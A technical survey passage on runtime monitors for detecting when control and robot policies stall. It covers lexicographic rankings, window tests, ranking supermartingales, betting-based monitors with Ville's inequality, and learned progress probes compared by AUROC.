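Even a sensible progress measure can rise when a policy is doing the right thing. A standard control test is to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) uses a version in which the motor provides only a fifth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The pendulum has to swing back and forth to build up momentum, so its angle from upright increases repeatedly before it succeeds. A monitor that raised an alarm at every increase would interrupt the swinging that the policy needs to succeed.

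One remedy is a lexicographic ranking, which compares several numbers in order of importance, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, then their second, and so on. A robot in a dead end might use the pair (stages left, distance to the end of the current stage). The distance must decrease during each stage but may increase when the number of stages left decreases. If each stage starts at most D from its end and every step reduces the distance by at least ε, k stages take at most kD/ε steps.

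The Ackermann function, which Nguyễn and colleagues use as an example, follows this pattern. It takes two numbers, m and n, and calls itself with either a smaller m and any n, or the same m and a smaller n. When the call (1, 1) leads to (0, 2), n grows but m falls. In a faulty version, (1, 1) leads to (1, 2), and their monitor stops the program at that call.

*Checking Qualitative Liveness Properties of Replicated Systems with Stochastic Scheduling* (Blondin, Esparza and colleagues, 2020) uses stages to prove that groups of identical, randomly scheduled programs eventually reach a desired outcome. The stages form a graph without loops, and each has a certificate that the system will eventually move on. Every state must have some possible continuation that lowers the certificate's value, but the value does not have to fall at every step. This is enough because a randomly scheduled system with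 finitely many states will almost surely follow such a continuation eventually.

This condition is enough to prove F goal but much too weak for a monitor. If a wall behind the slope robot limits it to finitely many positions, distance satisfies the condition even with a = 1/2, since a forward step is always possible. Distance is then a valid certificate, but the robot still needs about 10⁴⁸ steps to reach the goal.

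Stages require an engineer to know the structure of the task. A simpler method is to record the best value so far and raise an alarm if it has not improved by a minimum amount within a set number of steps, called the patience limit. The inactivity timer for the slope robot worked this way, with a minimum improvement of one unit and a patience limit of 270 steps. The limit must be longer than the longest legitimate detour. Suppose the robot has driven 2 units into a dead end on flat ground. At its usual pace, it needs about 400 steps to back out and at least another 400 to get as close to the goal as before, so any limit below 800 would usually cause a false alarm. But a longer limit would leave a real stall undetected for at least 800 steps.

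A window test compares the current value with the value a fixed number of steps earlier and raises an alarm if the drop is too small. It ignores increases within the window. Long and colleagues prove the soundness of a related condition for deterministic systems. Their generalized Lyapunov function may rise at individual steps, as long as a weighted average of its next M values is below its current value:

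(1/M) Σ σᵢ V(xᵢ) < V(x₀), where i runs from 1 to M.

The weights σᵢ are nonnegative and average at least 1. Putting all the weight on the first step gives the ordinary Lyapunov condition. Putting it all on the last step gives a window test that requires V to be lower after M steps than at the start.

To find such functions for trained policies, Long and colleagues added a learned correction to the policy's value function and trained the weights alongside it. The condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum, with M = 15, and at all 1,000,000 for a pole balanced on a cart, with M = 20. Sampling does not prove that it holds everywhere. In a separate experiment with jointly trained policies, they verified the condition formally. Allowing temporary increases by raising M from 1 to 3 more than doubled the volume of the region in which they could guarantee that a pendulum stabilises,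 from 42.87 to 89.59.

### A window test on the slope

A window also averages out random slips, so it suits the slope robot. On flat ground, the robot's distance falls by an average of 200 × 0.005 = 1.0 over 200 steps. The change in distance per step has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.0087, so the total drop over the window has a standard deviation of 0.0087 × √200, or about 0.12. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the drop over the last 200 steps is below 0.5, which is about four standard deviations below the average.

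With a = 1/2, the robot enters the slope at distance 7 near step 600, and its average gap to distance 6 then shrinks by a factor of e every 200 steps. At step 800, the average drop over the window is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. It falls below 0.5 near step 850, about 250 steps after entry. The alarm often comes somewhat earlier by chance, because a few extra slips are enough to trigger it once the average drop is close to the threshold.

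The false-alarm rate needs more care, because the monitor tests a new window at every step. A drop below 0.5 requires at least 76 slips in 200 steps, when 50 are normal. For one window on flat ground, the probability is about 0.000033. A healthy run contains about 1,600 windows, and the simplest estimate is a union bound, which adds up their probabilities. The result is 5.3 per cent. (Approximating the number of slips by a normal distribution gives 3.6 per cent, which is too low.)

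The simple bound counts the same cluster of slips many times, since neighbouring windows share 199 of their 200 steps. After the first window, an alarm can begin only when the number of slips rises from 75 to 76. This requires a slip to enter the window as a forward step leaves it, with exactly 75 slips among the 199 steps the two windows share. The probability of this is about 0.0000045 per step. Adding this up over a healthy run gives less than 1 per cent.

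The window test is therefore slightly faster than the inactivity timer, which took 270 steps, and causes fewer than a fifth as many false alarms. It is much faster than the fixed deadline, which took about 1,320 steps.

The calculation requires the slip probability. If it is unknown, an engineer can record 99 healthy runs, note the smallest 200-step drop in each, and use the fifth smallest of these 99 drops as the threshold. By the same ranking argument as for timeouts, the smallest drop in a new healthy run has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below the threshold. This limit applies to all the windows in a run together, so no union bound is needed.

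The test also raises alarms on slopes that the robot can climb. With a = 1/4, the average drop falls below the 0.5 threshold about 380 steps after the robot enters the slope, although the robot reaches the goal after about 4,300 steps. With a = 1/8, the average drop only falls to about 0.53, but random slips push it below the threshold in most runs. These alarms are correct if the contract requires an average advance of 0.005 per step everywhere, because the robot is not keeping that pace, but they are false if it requires only that the robot reach the goal.

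## Progress measures that fall only on average

A ranking function has to fall at every step, which a robot on uncertain ground cannot guarantee. The slope robot is twice as likely to slip when it is stuck at distance 6 as when it is on flat ground, so one slip is only weak evidence of a stall, and the next forward step cancels more than half of that evidence. In a random environment, progress can only be guaranteed on average. The monitor then has to judge that average from a single run, even though each step starts from a slightly different place.

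### Ranking supermartingales

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, use a stricter kind, the ranking supermartingale, to prove that programs with random choices finish. It gives every state x a number V(x) that never drops below some fixed limit. At every state outside the goal it satisfies

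E[V(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ = x] ≤ V(x) − c,

where Xₙ is the state at step n, E stands for the expected value, and c > 0 is the promised average decrease.

In one of their examples, a tortoise starts a race 30 units ahead of a hare and moves 1 unit per round. The hare stays put with probability 1/2 and otherwise jumps a random distance between 0 and 10. The tortoise's lead can grow for many rounds in a row, but on average it shrinks by 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 per round, so the hare overtakes with probability 1.

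The proof adds c back to V for every step taken before the goal, then holds V fixed and stops adding c once the system arrives. The resulting sum is still a supermartingale and still bounded below, so by a standard theorem it converges to a finite value with probability 1. If the sum converged on a run that never reached the goal, V would equal the sum minus c times the number of steps, so it would fall without bound, contradicting its lower bound.

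If V is never negative, the same sum shows that the mean number of steps is at most V(x₀)/c. For the robot on flat ground, where V is the remaining distance and c = 0.005, the bound equals the true mean of 1,800 steps. *Automated Termination Analysis of Polynomial Probabilistic Programs* (2020) uses the term "positive almost-sure termination" for this stronger result, that the mean number of steps is finite.

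Some systems reach their goal with probability 1 but have no ranking supermartingale. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a counter that goes up or down by one with equal probability until it drops below zero. The mean time this takes is infinite, and a ranking supermartingale would require it to be finite.

Even the stuck robot has a progress measure that falls on average. Let V(x) be the expected number of steps remaining from x. V falls by exactly 1 per step on average, including on the slope with a = 1/2, where it starts at around 10⁴⁸. A contract meant to exclude stalls therefore has to fix both V and c, the minimum average decrease per step, because only the ratio V/c bounds the expected time.

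Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, give a related certificate for a different contract, which requires the system to reach its goal without touching a hazard, with probability at least p. Their V is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least 1/(1 − p) in the hazard. Outside the goal, it must fall by a fixed amount on average wherever it is no higher than 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, V would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 20 before the system could hit the hazard, which happens with probability at most 5 per cent.

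*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduces Streett supermartingales for goals that recur, such as returning to a dock infinitely often. In the dock example, V must fall on average while the robot is away and may rise by a limited amount when the robot is at the dock.

### Betting against the certificate

All these certificates limit the average change in V at each state. Giacobbe and colleagues test that limit with an imaginary bettor, who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that V will do worse than promised. For a ranking supermartingale, each step before the goal works as follows:

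1. Before the step, the monitor computes a loss bound B > 0, which limits how far V can beat its promise in one step. It also chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only earlier observations.
2. After the step, it computes the corrected change D = V(Xₙ₊₁) − V(Xₙ) + c. A positive D means that V fell by less than c, or rose.
3. It divides D by B to get the score W = D/B. Since D is at least −B, W is at least −1.
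4. It multiplies the wealth by 1 + λW.
5. It raises an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability that the engineer is willing to accept.

With δ = 0.05, the alarm comes at a wealth of 20. (For other certificates, the monitor subtracts the allowed change at the current state where this version adds c.)

For the slope robot, V is the distance and c is 0.005. A forward step gives D = −0.01 + 0.005 = −0.005, and a slip gives D = 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. Giacobbe and colleagues set B to 0.02, so W is −1/4 on a forward step and 3/4 on a slip. If the slip probability is p, the average score is

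(3/4)p − (1/4)(1 − p) = p − 1/4.

This is zero on flat ground and 1/4 at distance 6 on the slope with a = 1/2. A bettor who staked everything at distance 6 would multiply the wealth by 1.75 at each slip and by 0.75 at each forward step. One slip and one forward step together multiply it by about 1.31, so the wealth would typically grow from 1 to 20 in about 22 steps. The same stake on flat ground would typically lose money, since one slip and three forward steps multiply the wealth by 0.74.

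### Why false alarms are rare

If the certificate's guarantee holds for the real system, the expected next score, given everything observed so far, is zero or less. The monitor chooses λ before the step, so the expected next wealth is the present wealth times (1 + λE[W]), which is at most the present wealth. The wealth also cannot become negative, because λ ≤ 1 and W ≥ −1. It is therefore a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1.

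Ville's inequality states that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. To prove it, freeze the wealth as soon as it reaches 1/δ. Freezing keeps it a supermartingale, so its expected value at any step n is at most 1. In every run with an alarm by step n, the frozen wealth is at least 1/δ, and in all other runs it is at least 0. Hence

1 ≥ E[frozen wealth at step n] ≥ (1/δ) × P(alarm by step n),

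and the probability of an alarm by step n is at most δ. This limit is the same for every n, so it also holds for a run of unlimited length. Ville himself called the result a theorem of gamblers' ruin, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*. A gambler in a fair casino who starts with one coin and plays on until he has twenty will succeed at most one time in twenty.

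The proof does not depend on the shape of the noise, the length of the run or how well the stakes are chosen. The betting monitor can therefore check after every step, however long the run, without correcting for repeated tests. Poorly chosen stakes make it slower to raise an alarm but do not cause extra false alarms.

Giacobbe and colleagues also cover systems that start well and deteriorate. The probability of an alarm before the step where the promise first fails is still at most δ. Their proof replaces all scores from that step on with zeros. The altered wealth satisfies Ville's inequality, and it equals the real wealth at any alarm before that step.

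The limit applies to each run separately. A robot that runs a subtask 100 times a day with δ = 0.05 could average up to five false alarms a day. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a similar betting monitor for safety certificates in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. They suggest halving δ from one run to the next if the limit has to cover a whole series. The alarm threshold then doubles with every run, so violations in later runs take longer to detect.

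Cao and colleagues also measured false alarms in two systems where they knew the certificate was valid. They set a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent and simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. The worst starting state had a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent in one system, and the other system had no alarms.

### How fast a bettor could be on the slope

A bettor who knew the slip probability p at every distance would make the wealth grow fastest by staking the smaller of (16/3)(p − 1/4) and 1. When the stake is below 1, a slip multiplies the wealth by 4p and a forward step multiplies it by (4/3)(1 − p). Each factor is the step's probability on the slope divided by its probability on flat ground.

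This bettor stakes nothing during the first 600 steps, so it loses nothing. With a = 1/2, the stake grows from 0 at distance 7 to 2/3 at distance 6.5. The wealth reaches 20 roughly 155 steps after the slope begins, near step 755. The robot is then still close to distance 6.5 and advancing at about half its old speed, so the alarm comes before it is fully stuck. The window test, the fastest of the earlier monitors, needed about 250 steps from the same point. Tightening the false-alarm limit δ to 1 per cent raises the required wealth to 100, which takes only about 30 more steps to reach.

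The result depends heavily on the bounds used in the score. Suppose the engineer knew only that distance cannot become negative and that the allowed change is at most zero. Giacobbe and colleagues show that the monitor is still valid if B is the current distance and D omits the 0.005. But it then tests only whether the robot moves backwards on average, and the scores shrink to about ±0.0017 at distance 6. The robot drifts backwards at distances slightly below 6, but a bettor who bet everything at those distances and nothing elsewhere would need about 90,000 steps to reach 20.

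Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a general guarantee of detection. If the violation lasts for N observations, the monitor raises an alarm by the end of them with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that

N ≥ (8/ε²) · log(1/(δργ)).

Here ε is a lower limit on the expected score at each of these observations, δ is the false-alarm limit, ρ is the strategy's wealth when the violation begins, and γ is the accepted probability of missing the violation. The logarithm is natural. The guarantee assumes that no score exceeds 1 and that the strategy stakes ε/2 throughout.

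With δ = γ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, if the stuck robot stayed exactly at distance 6, ε would be 1/4 and the formula would require 767 observations. But the robot wanders, so ε = 1/8 is safer, because it covers every distance from 3.5 to 6.5. The formula then requires about 3,070 observations, counted from when the robot has settled below 6.5.

The formula is much slower than the informed bettor because it must hold for the worst noise its assumptions allow, and because its stakes are small. Even a constant stake of 1/8 at distance 6 would reach 20 after about 100 steps on average. The formula is more useful for showing that halving the violation quadruples the required time, while a stricter false-alarm limit increases it only logarithmically.

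### Learning when to bet

In practice the slip probabilities are unknown, so the monitor predicts the next score from earlier ones. Giacobbe and colleagues' simpler rule sets the stake to S/(2U), where S is the weighted sum of past scores and U is the weighted sum of their squares. The stake is capped at 1/2 and is zero if S is negative. The rule comes from the inequality log(1 + λW) ≥ λW − λ²W², where λ is the stake and W is the score, which holds for stakes up to 1/2. Adding this up over past steps gives a lower limit of λS − λ²U on the logarithmic growth that a constant stake would have achieved, and λ = S/(2U) maximises this limit. A second rule directly finds the stake that would have given the highest past growth.

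The weights determine how much each past score counts. At step 800 on the slope with a = 1/2, the expected score is about 0.16. The last 200 scores average about 0.09, but all 800 average only about 0.02 because the first 600 come from flat ground. A bettor who gives recent scores more weight therefore makes larger bets sooner.

Weighting past scores by how close their starting states are to the current one helps when a robot repeatedly has trouble in the same place. Suppose a delivery robot struggles at one doorway and makes good time everywhere else. Its average score may be negative over both the whole run and the last few minutes, so neither equal nor recent weighting leads to a bet. Weighting by closeness gives the earlier scores from the doorway more influence whenever the robot returns there.

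The best distance to look back isn't known in advance, so the monitor splits its wealth among several bettors with different scales. If five bettors get equal shares, any one of them acting alone has to grow its share five times as much to raise an alarm. The monitor also keeps a reserve and gives part of it to new accounts every 256 observations, because an old account may have lost most of its wealth during the healthy part of a run. This only moves wealth around, so the proof of the false-alarm limit still applies. But late accounts start with little wealth. In one funding scheme, the eleventh receives 1/132 of the original amount.

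A monitor can watch V itself and raise an alarm when V(Xₙ)/V(X₀) reaches 20. If V is a non-negative supermartingale, this ratio is one too, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%. Cao and colleagues show that this amounts to a betting monitor with one fixed staking rule. It makes some sense for safety certificates, whose values rise towards danger, but it is useless for progress, because the slope robot would have to retreat from distance 10 to distance 200 before the alarm sounded.

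### What the monitor detected

Giacobbe and colleagues compared equal, recent and nearby weighting on three simulated control systems with certificates that they had checked for normal conditions. One controls the temperature of a building and another the levels in two tanks. The third is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that here steers a moving object to rest at a target. They then disturbed each system for up to 32,768 observations per run, with δ = 0.05. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 with an alarm, followed by the median delay in observations where at least half the runs had one:

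| Disturbance | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building: heating 8% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building: heating 12% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks: inflow bursts, probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks: inflow bursts, probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| LQR: control signal 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| LQR: control signal 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

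The building's results resemble those of the robot with the difficult doorway. With heating 8 per cent weaker, the promise fails at about a quarter of the observations. The average score is 0.015 at those observations but −0.029 over the whole run, so a bettor who weights all scores equally rarely has reason to bet. With nearby weighting, the bettor finds the temperatures at which the promise fails and bets only there.

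In the LQR system, the violation is present at every observation, so nearby weighting has nothing to single out. The weaker disturbance's average score is a quarter of the stronger one's, so by the detection formula it should take about sixteen times as long to detect. With equal weights, that is 16 × 2,241, or about 36,000 observations, slightly more than a run contains. This is consistent with the 19 detections out of 50.

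No weighting had the shortest delay in every test. In artificial tests where the violation started after thousands of healthy observations, the median delay was 3,204 observations with equal weights and 668 with a mixture of five memory lengths. When the violation was constant from the start, equal weights took 2,126 observations and a mixture of five spatial ranges took 3,351. On the robot's own slope, with *a* set to 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4, the median delay was 588 observations with equal weights, 441 with the best memory length and 447 with the best spatial range.

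Some violations on the slope are too small for any bettor to detect reliably. With a = 1/16, the robot loses at most a quarter of its speed and crosses the slope in about 920 steps, about 120 steps late. Even the informed bettor would reach a wealth of 20 in only about two runs out of three. An operator who wants the robot to arrive would hardly mind such a short delay.

The largest experiment used 16 neural controllers, each with its own neural certificate, under three strengths of disturbance. When the monitor tested only that V did not increase on average, nearby weighting raised an alarm in 43.1 per cent of runs, and the other two did so in about 11 per cent. When the monitor tested for a small average decrease on the same runs, all three figures rose to between 76 and 81 per cent at the strictest setting.

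These percentages are not detection rates, because the true share of runs with a violation is unknown. Giacobbe and colleagues had slowed the systems down to obtain longer runs, and nobody had verified the certificates for the slowed versions, even without a disturbance, so alarms in the undisturbed runs are not necessarily false. The result still suggests that learned certificates often fail in particular regions, since nearby weighting found so many more violations.

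### Certificates, sensors and sudden failures

Most learned policies come without the certificate that the monitor needs. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that their kind of certificate exists whenever a system with countably many states meets a temporal-logic requirement with probability 1, but finding it is a separate problem. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that automatic searches succeed much more often with a weaker non-negativity condition on the certificate.

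An engineer without a proof can still use the bets. Ville's inequality needs only a measure V, a promised rate c and a valid loss bound. V does not have to certify anything, so it could be straight-line distance, for example. An alarm means that the robot has probably not kept the promised rate. Whether this amounts to a stall depends on how well the engineer chose V.

The proof also assumes that the monitor can compute V from the true state. If a sensor measures the distance with an independent random error at every step, a higher reading usually follows one that is too low. The expected score after a low reading can therefore be positive even when the robot is on course, so the limit δ no longer holds. Cao and colleagues leave systems with partly hidden states to future work.

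Finally, evidence takes time to build up. Cao and colleagues tested their safety monitor on a robot arm whose learned policy follows instructions in everyday language, such as to put a bowl on a plate. They injected faults such as rotated motion commands into 180 runs and locked the arm's joints when the monitor raised an alarm. This reduced the number of runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 to 19. To get early alarms, they lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent. Even so, the arm sometimes left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the wealth had grown enough to trigger an alarm.

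## Progress estimates learned from robot demonstrations

The progress measures described so far are calculated from a known state, such as the robot's distance from its goal. A policy that packs boxes or clears tables usually receives only camera images and perhaps a written instruction, and no formula gives the distance between an image and "the knife is in the bowl". But engineers have demonstrations, the recordings of successful runs that the policy learned to imitate. Each image's position in a recording, from 0 for the first image to 1 for the last, serves as a rough progress label, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

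### Asking a vision-language model

Researchers still compare new monitors with Sentinel, which used no such labels. Agia, Sinha and colleagues designed it for diffusion policies in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). These policies generate a short plan of future actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policies in the paper plan 16 actions, carry out the first 4 or 8, and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap.

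One of Sentinel's two parts checks this overlap. It samples many plans at each planning step, measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous step, and adds the difference to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit that 95 per cent of successful calibration runs stayed below. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon exceeds this limit.

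A stalled robot can keep producing nearly the same plan, so checking its plans for consistency can miss the failure. Sentinel therefore also sends the video so far to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, to check whether the task is still on course. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), gives the full prompt, which includes the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model has to write its own questions about how the robot and the objects move, answer them, and then choose between "ok" and "failure". Agia found that this gave more accurate descriptions than supplying the questions. The model is also instructed to report a failure only if the robot is unlikely to finish in the time left.

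In two simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed by not progressing, the overlap check caught 44 per cent of failures and the combination caught 93 per cent, with a 7 per cent increase in the false-alarm rate. In a box-closing task, GPT-4o wrongly flagged every successful run as a failure when given a single image, but only 9 per cent of them when given the video. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

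The threshold for the chair task came from only 10 successful runs, although the conformal rule needs at least 19 to limit false alarms to 5 per cent. GPT-4o's outputs have no such guarantee, and took 14 seconds on average to arrive. The experiments queried the model only twice per run, so a stall that began just after the first query went unchecked until the second.

Agia's thesis repeats most of the 2024 results and notes that Sentinel's two types of failure may not cover every case, and that a guarantee that the monitor catches failures would require failed runs for calibration. For future policies, Agia suggests a slow planning model that directs and monitors a fast controller.

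### A linear readout of the policy's activations

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes the progress estimate from the policy itself. The policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. If the right movement depends on how far the task has advanced, the activations may already contain that information.

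For a successful run of T steps, the label at step t is the share of the run that remains:

ζ = 1 − t/T.

Bhardwaj and colleagues feed the recorded images through the policy, average one layer's activations into a single vector z, and use linear regression to fit an estimate

ζ̂ = w·z + b.

The weights w and the offset b total about 2,000 numbers, and the policy stays unchanged. ζ̂ is a fraction of a successful run's duration, unlike the value functions discussed earlier, which can give a number of remaining steps.

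A single estimate cannot reveal a stall, because a robot that is halfway through its task may be passing through or stuck there. The monitor therefore compares the estimate with a schedule. If successful runs take μ steps on average, a run on schedule has a share of 1 − t/μ left at step t. The alarm score is the difference:

s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ).

The monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold δ. Being ahead of schedule gives a negative score and has no penalty.

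Writing p = 1 − ζ̂ for the estimated share completed turns the alarm condition into

t > μ(p + δ).

This is a timeout whose limit moves later as the estimated progress rises. If the estimate freezes, the limit stops moving, and the score grows by 1/μ at every step until the alarm sounds. A robot that freezes while exactly on schedule triggers the alarm δμ steps later, whether it freezes early or late in the task. If it was ahead of schedule, the alarm takes longer because the score must first make up for that lead.

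To see the effect of the schedule, suppose a perfect probe recovers the slope robot's distance x from images, so p = (10 − x)/9, and μ is 1,800 steps. A threshold of about 0.08 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on flat ground. A standstill would trigger the alarm after 0.08 × 1,800, or 144 steps. With a = 1/2, the robot slows gradually, so the alarm comes about 300 steps after it enters the slope. That is slightly later than with the window test (250 steps) or the inactivity timer (270), but about 1,000 steps earlier than with the fixed deadline.

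Slow successes cause false alarms even with a perfect probe. In a run that takes T steps, the score just before arrival is T/μ − 1, so any run longer than (1 + δ)μ triggers an alarm. On the slope with a = 1/8, the robot reaches its goal after about 2,110 steps with a final score of 0.17, twice the threshold. Whether this alarm is false depends on the contract, as with the window test.

### How the probe compares with other monitors

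Most of this research reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate AUROC for whole runs using each run's highest score.

They compared their probe with several types of monitor:

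- *SAFE* (2025) trains a small classifier on the policy's activations, using both successful and failed runs. One version adds up its outputs over the run, and another uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.
- *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, which looks for unfamiliar images that coincide with uncertain actions. It needs no failed runs.
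- FAIL-Detect also learns only from successes, and its score rises when activations look unlike those of successful runs.
- Robometer, from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video.

The simulated tests used 600 runs of six tasks, and half of the runs failed. In the table, "new tasks" means that the monitor was trained on three tasks and tested on the other three. The last two columns give the share of failures caught by the midpoint and by the end of a run, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

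| Monitor | AUROC, whole runs | AUROC, new tasks | Caught by middle | Caught by end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE, summed outputs | 0.930 | 0.896 | 8% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.923 | 0.859 | 37% | 72% |
| FAIL-Detect, activations | 0.904 | 0.634 | – | – |
| FIPER, images only | 0.874 | 0.661 | – | – |
| FIPER, actions only | 0.793 | 0.843 | – | – |
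| Robometer, as released | 0.779 | – | 8% | 33% |
| Robometer, retrained | 0.922 | – | 34% | 72% |

The probe nearly matches monitors that learned from failed runs, and it takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 for Robometer. It also stays accurate on new tasks, where FAIL-Detect loses most of its accuracy, probably because a new task looks unfamiliar even when it is going well. The comparison with FIPER is incomplete because Bhardwaj and colleagues tested its two halves separately, and its design depends on combining them.

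The probe's detection results are weaker than its AUROC of 0.909 suggests. It caught no failures in the first quarter of the run and missed 36 per cent of them altogether. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that it detected failures after 60 per cent of the run on average, but this average excludes the failures it missed. Counting each of those as detected at the end of the run raises the average to about 74 per cent.

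The tests on a real robot arm covered six tasks, with 10 successes and 10 failures per task. Here the AUROC compares individual moments before and after the start of each failure, which a person marked. The probe has the highest reported average of all the monitors, 0.78. However, its reported values for the six tasks are 0.87, 0.80, 0.81, 0.92, 0.66 and 0.26, and their unweighted average is 0.72. The same calculation for FAIL-Detect gives 0.76 instead of the reported 0.69, which puts it ahead of the probe. The reported averages may weight the tasks differently, and whether the probe ranks first depends on that weighting.

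The AUROC of 0.26 is for pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. It is well below 0.5, which means the probe usually scored moments after a spill as healthier than moments before one. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spills happen by chance during normal movements and occupy only a few pixels. When they trained the probe without the pouring task, its AUROC on that task was 0.84. It is hard to see why leaving out the relevant data would help so much, and there were only 10 failures, so the 0.26 may be partly noise or even a misprint.

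### How much of the score is a clock

AUROC does not measure when an alarm comes. A monitor that detects every failure only at the last step can score 1, although an operator would gain nothing from it.

A high AUROC for separating successful runs from failed ones can come from run length alone, without any information about progress. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows this in simulated tasks where successful runs stop at the goal and failed runs continue to the step limit. The median success took 13 planning steps and the median failure took 28. The number of planning steps alone had an AUROC of 1.000. Four failure detectors had AUROCs between 0.836 and 1.000 on whole runs, but only between 0.444 and 0.629 on the first five planning steps, which every run reached.

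Only 14 of those 500 runs failed, too few to show that the detectors were useless early on. A harder version of the tasks produced 51 failures. There, run length scored 0.999, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 over the first five steps, which suggests a weak early signal at best.

Many progress monitors rely partly on elapsed time. The progress probe adds t/μ to its estimate, one version of SAFE sums its outputs, and Sentinel accumulates differences between plans and includes the elapsed time in the prompt for its vision-language model. This is reasonable because a long run is more likely to have stalled, but an ordinary timeout already provides the same evidence. If the failures in the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues lasted longer than the successes, elapsed time alone accounts for part of the 0.909.

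Comparisons between runs can control for elapsed time in several ways. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) follows SAFE in scoring each run only up to the length of the task's shortest success. This is fair, but it excludes every stall that begins later. Li and colleagues instead compare only the runs still in progress at each step. For the progress probe, all runs of a task then have the same t/μ, so any difference in score must come from the activations. This method can also assess late stalls, although only unusually slow successes remain for comparison by then.

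On the harder tasks in this comparison, the detectors differed greatly in timing. One, which measured how much the policy's actions changed when Li and colleagues reworded the instruction, scored about 0.6 from the first planning step. Two others stayed at chance for the first seven steps but reached 0.70 to 0.79 by about the twelfth, close to when the median successful run finished.

Other measures account for detection delay directly. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) scales each run's duration to 1, assigns every missed failure a detection time of 1, and examines how the average detection time trades off against precision, the share of alarms that are correct. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a version of AUROC that counts a detection only if it comes no later than the failure. This suits a dropped cup better than a stall,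 which a monitor can hardly detect until it has lasted for some time.

AUROC also does not measure how often alarms are correct in practice. If a policy failed in one run out of ten, the probe, with its 64 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would raise about four false alarms for every six correct ones.

### What successful demonstrations leave out

The label 1 − t/T is accurate only when progress is steady. If a person pauses for three seconds during a demonstration, the label keeps falling although the images barely change. The regression averages over many recordings, so occasional pauses do little harm. A greater problem is that demonstrations contain few detours. A robot that puts a cup down to get a better grip may be doing the right thing, but the probe has hardly any examples from which to learn how much work remains in such cases.

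Robometer's training addresses part of this problem. Much like the probe, Robometer learns to predict the label t/T on demonstrations. It also trains on demonstrations played partly backwards, with labels that fall during the reversed part. In addition, it learns to choose the better of two videos, a task that requires no progress labels for failed runs. Liang and colleagues reduce every video to eight frames for this comparison so that the model cannot use length to choose.

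They then removed these additions to measure their effect. The table gives the results on new recordings from scenes absent from the training data. The recordings cover six types of robot, counting human hands as one, and three of the six were also absent from the training data. The first column is the correlation between estimated progress and time in successful runs. The second measures, from −1 to 1, how well the final estimates rank failed, partly successful and successful runs. The third is the average gap between the final estimates for successes and failures.

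| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, while the gap quadruples. An estimator can thus track successful runs almost perfectly and still give failed runs nearly the same final value. In a separate test on seven real tasks, the full version of Robometer achieved an average F1 score of 0.81 at detecting failures, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. (F1 combines precision with the share of failures caught, and its maximum is 1.)

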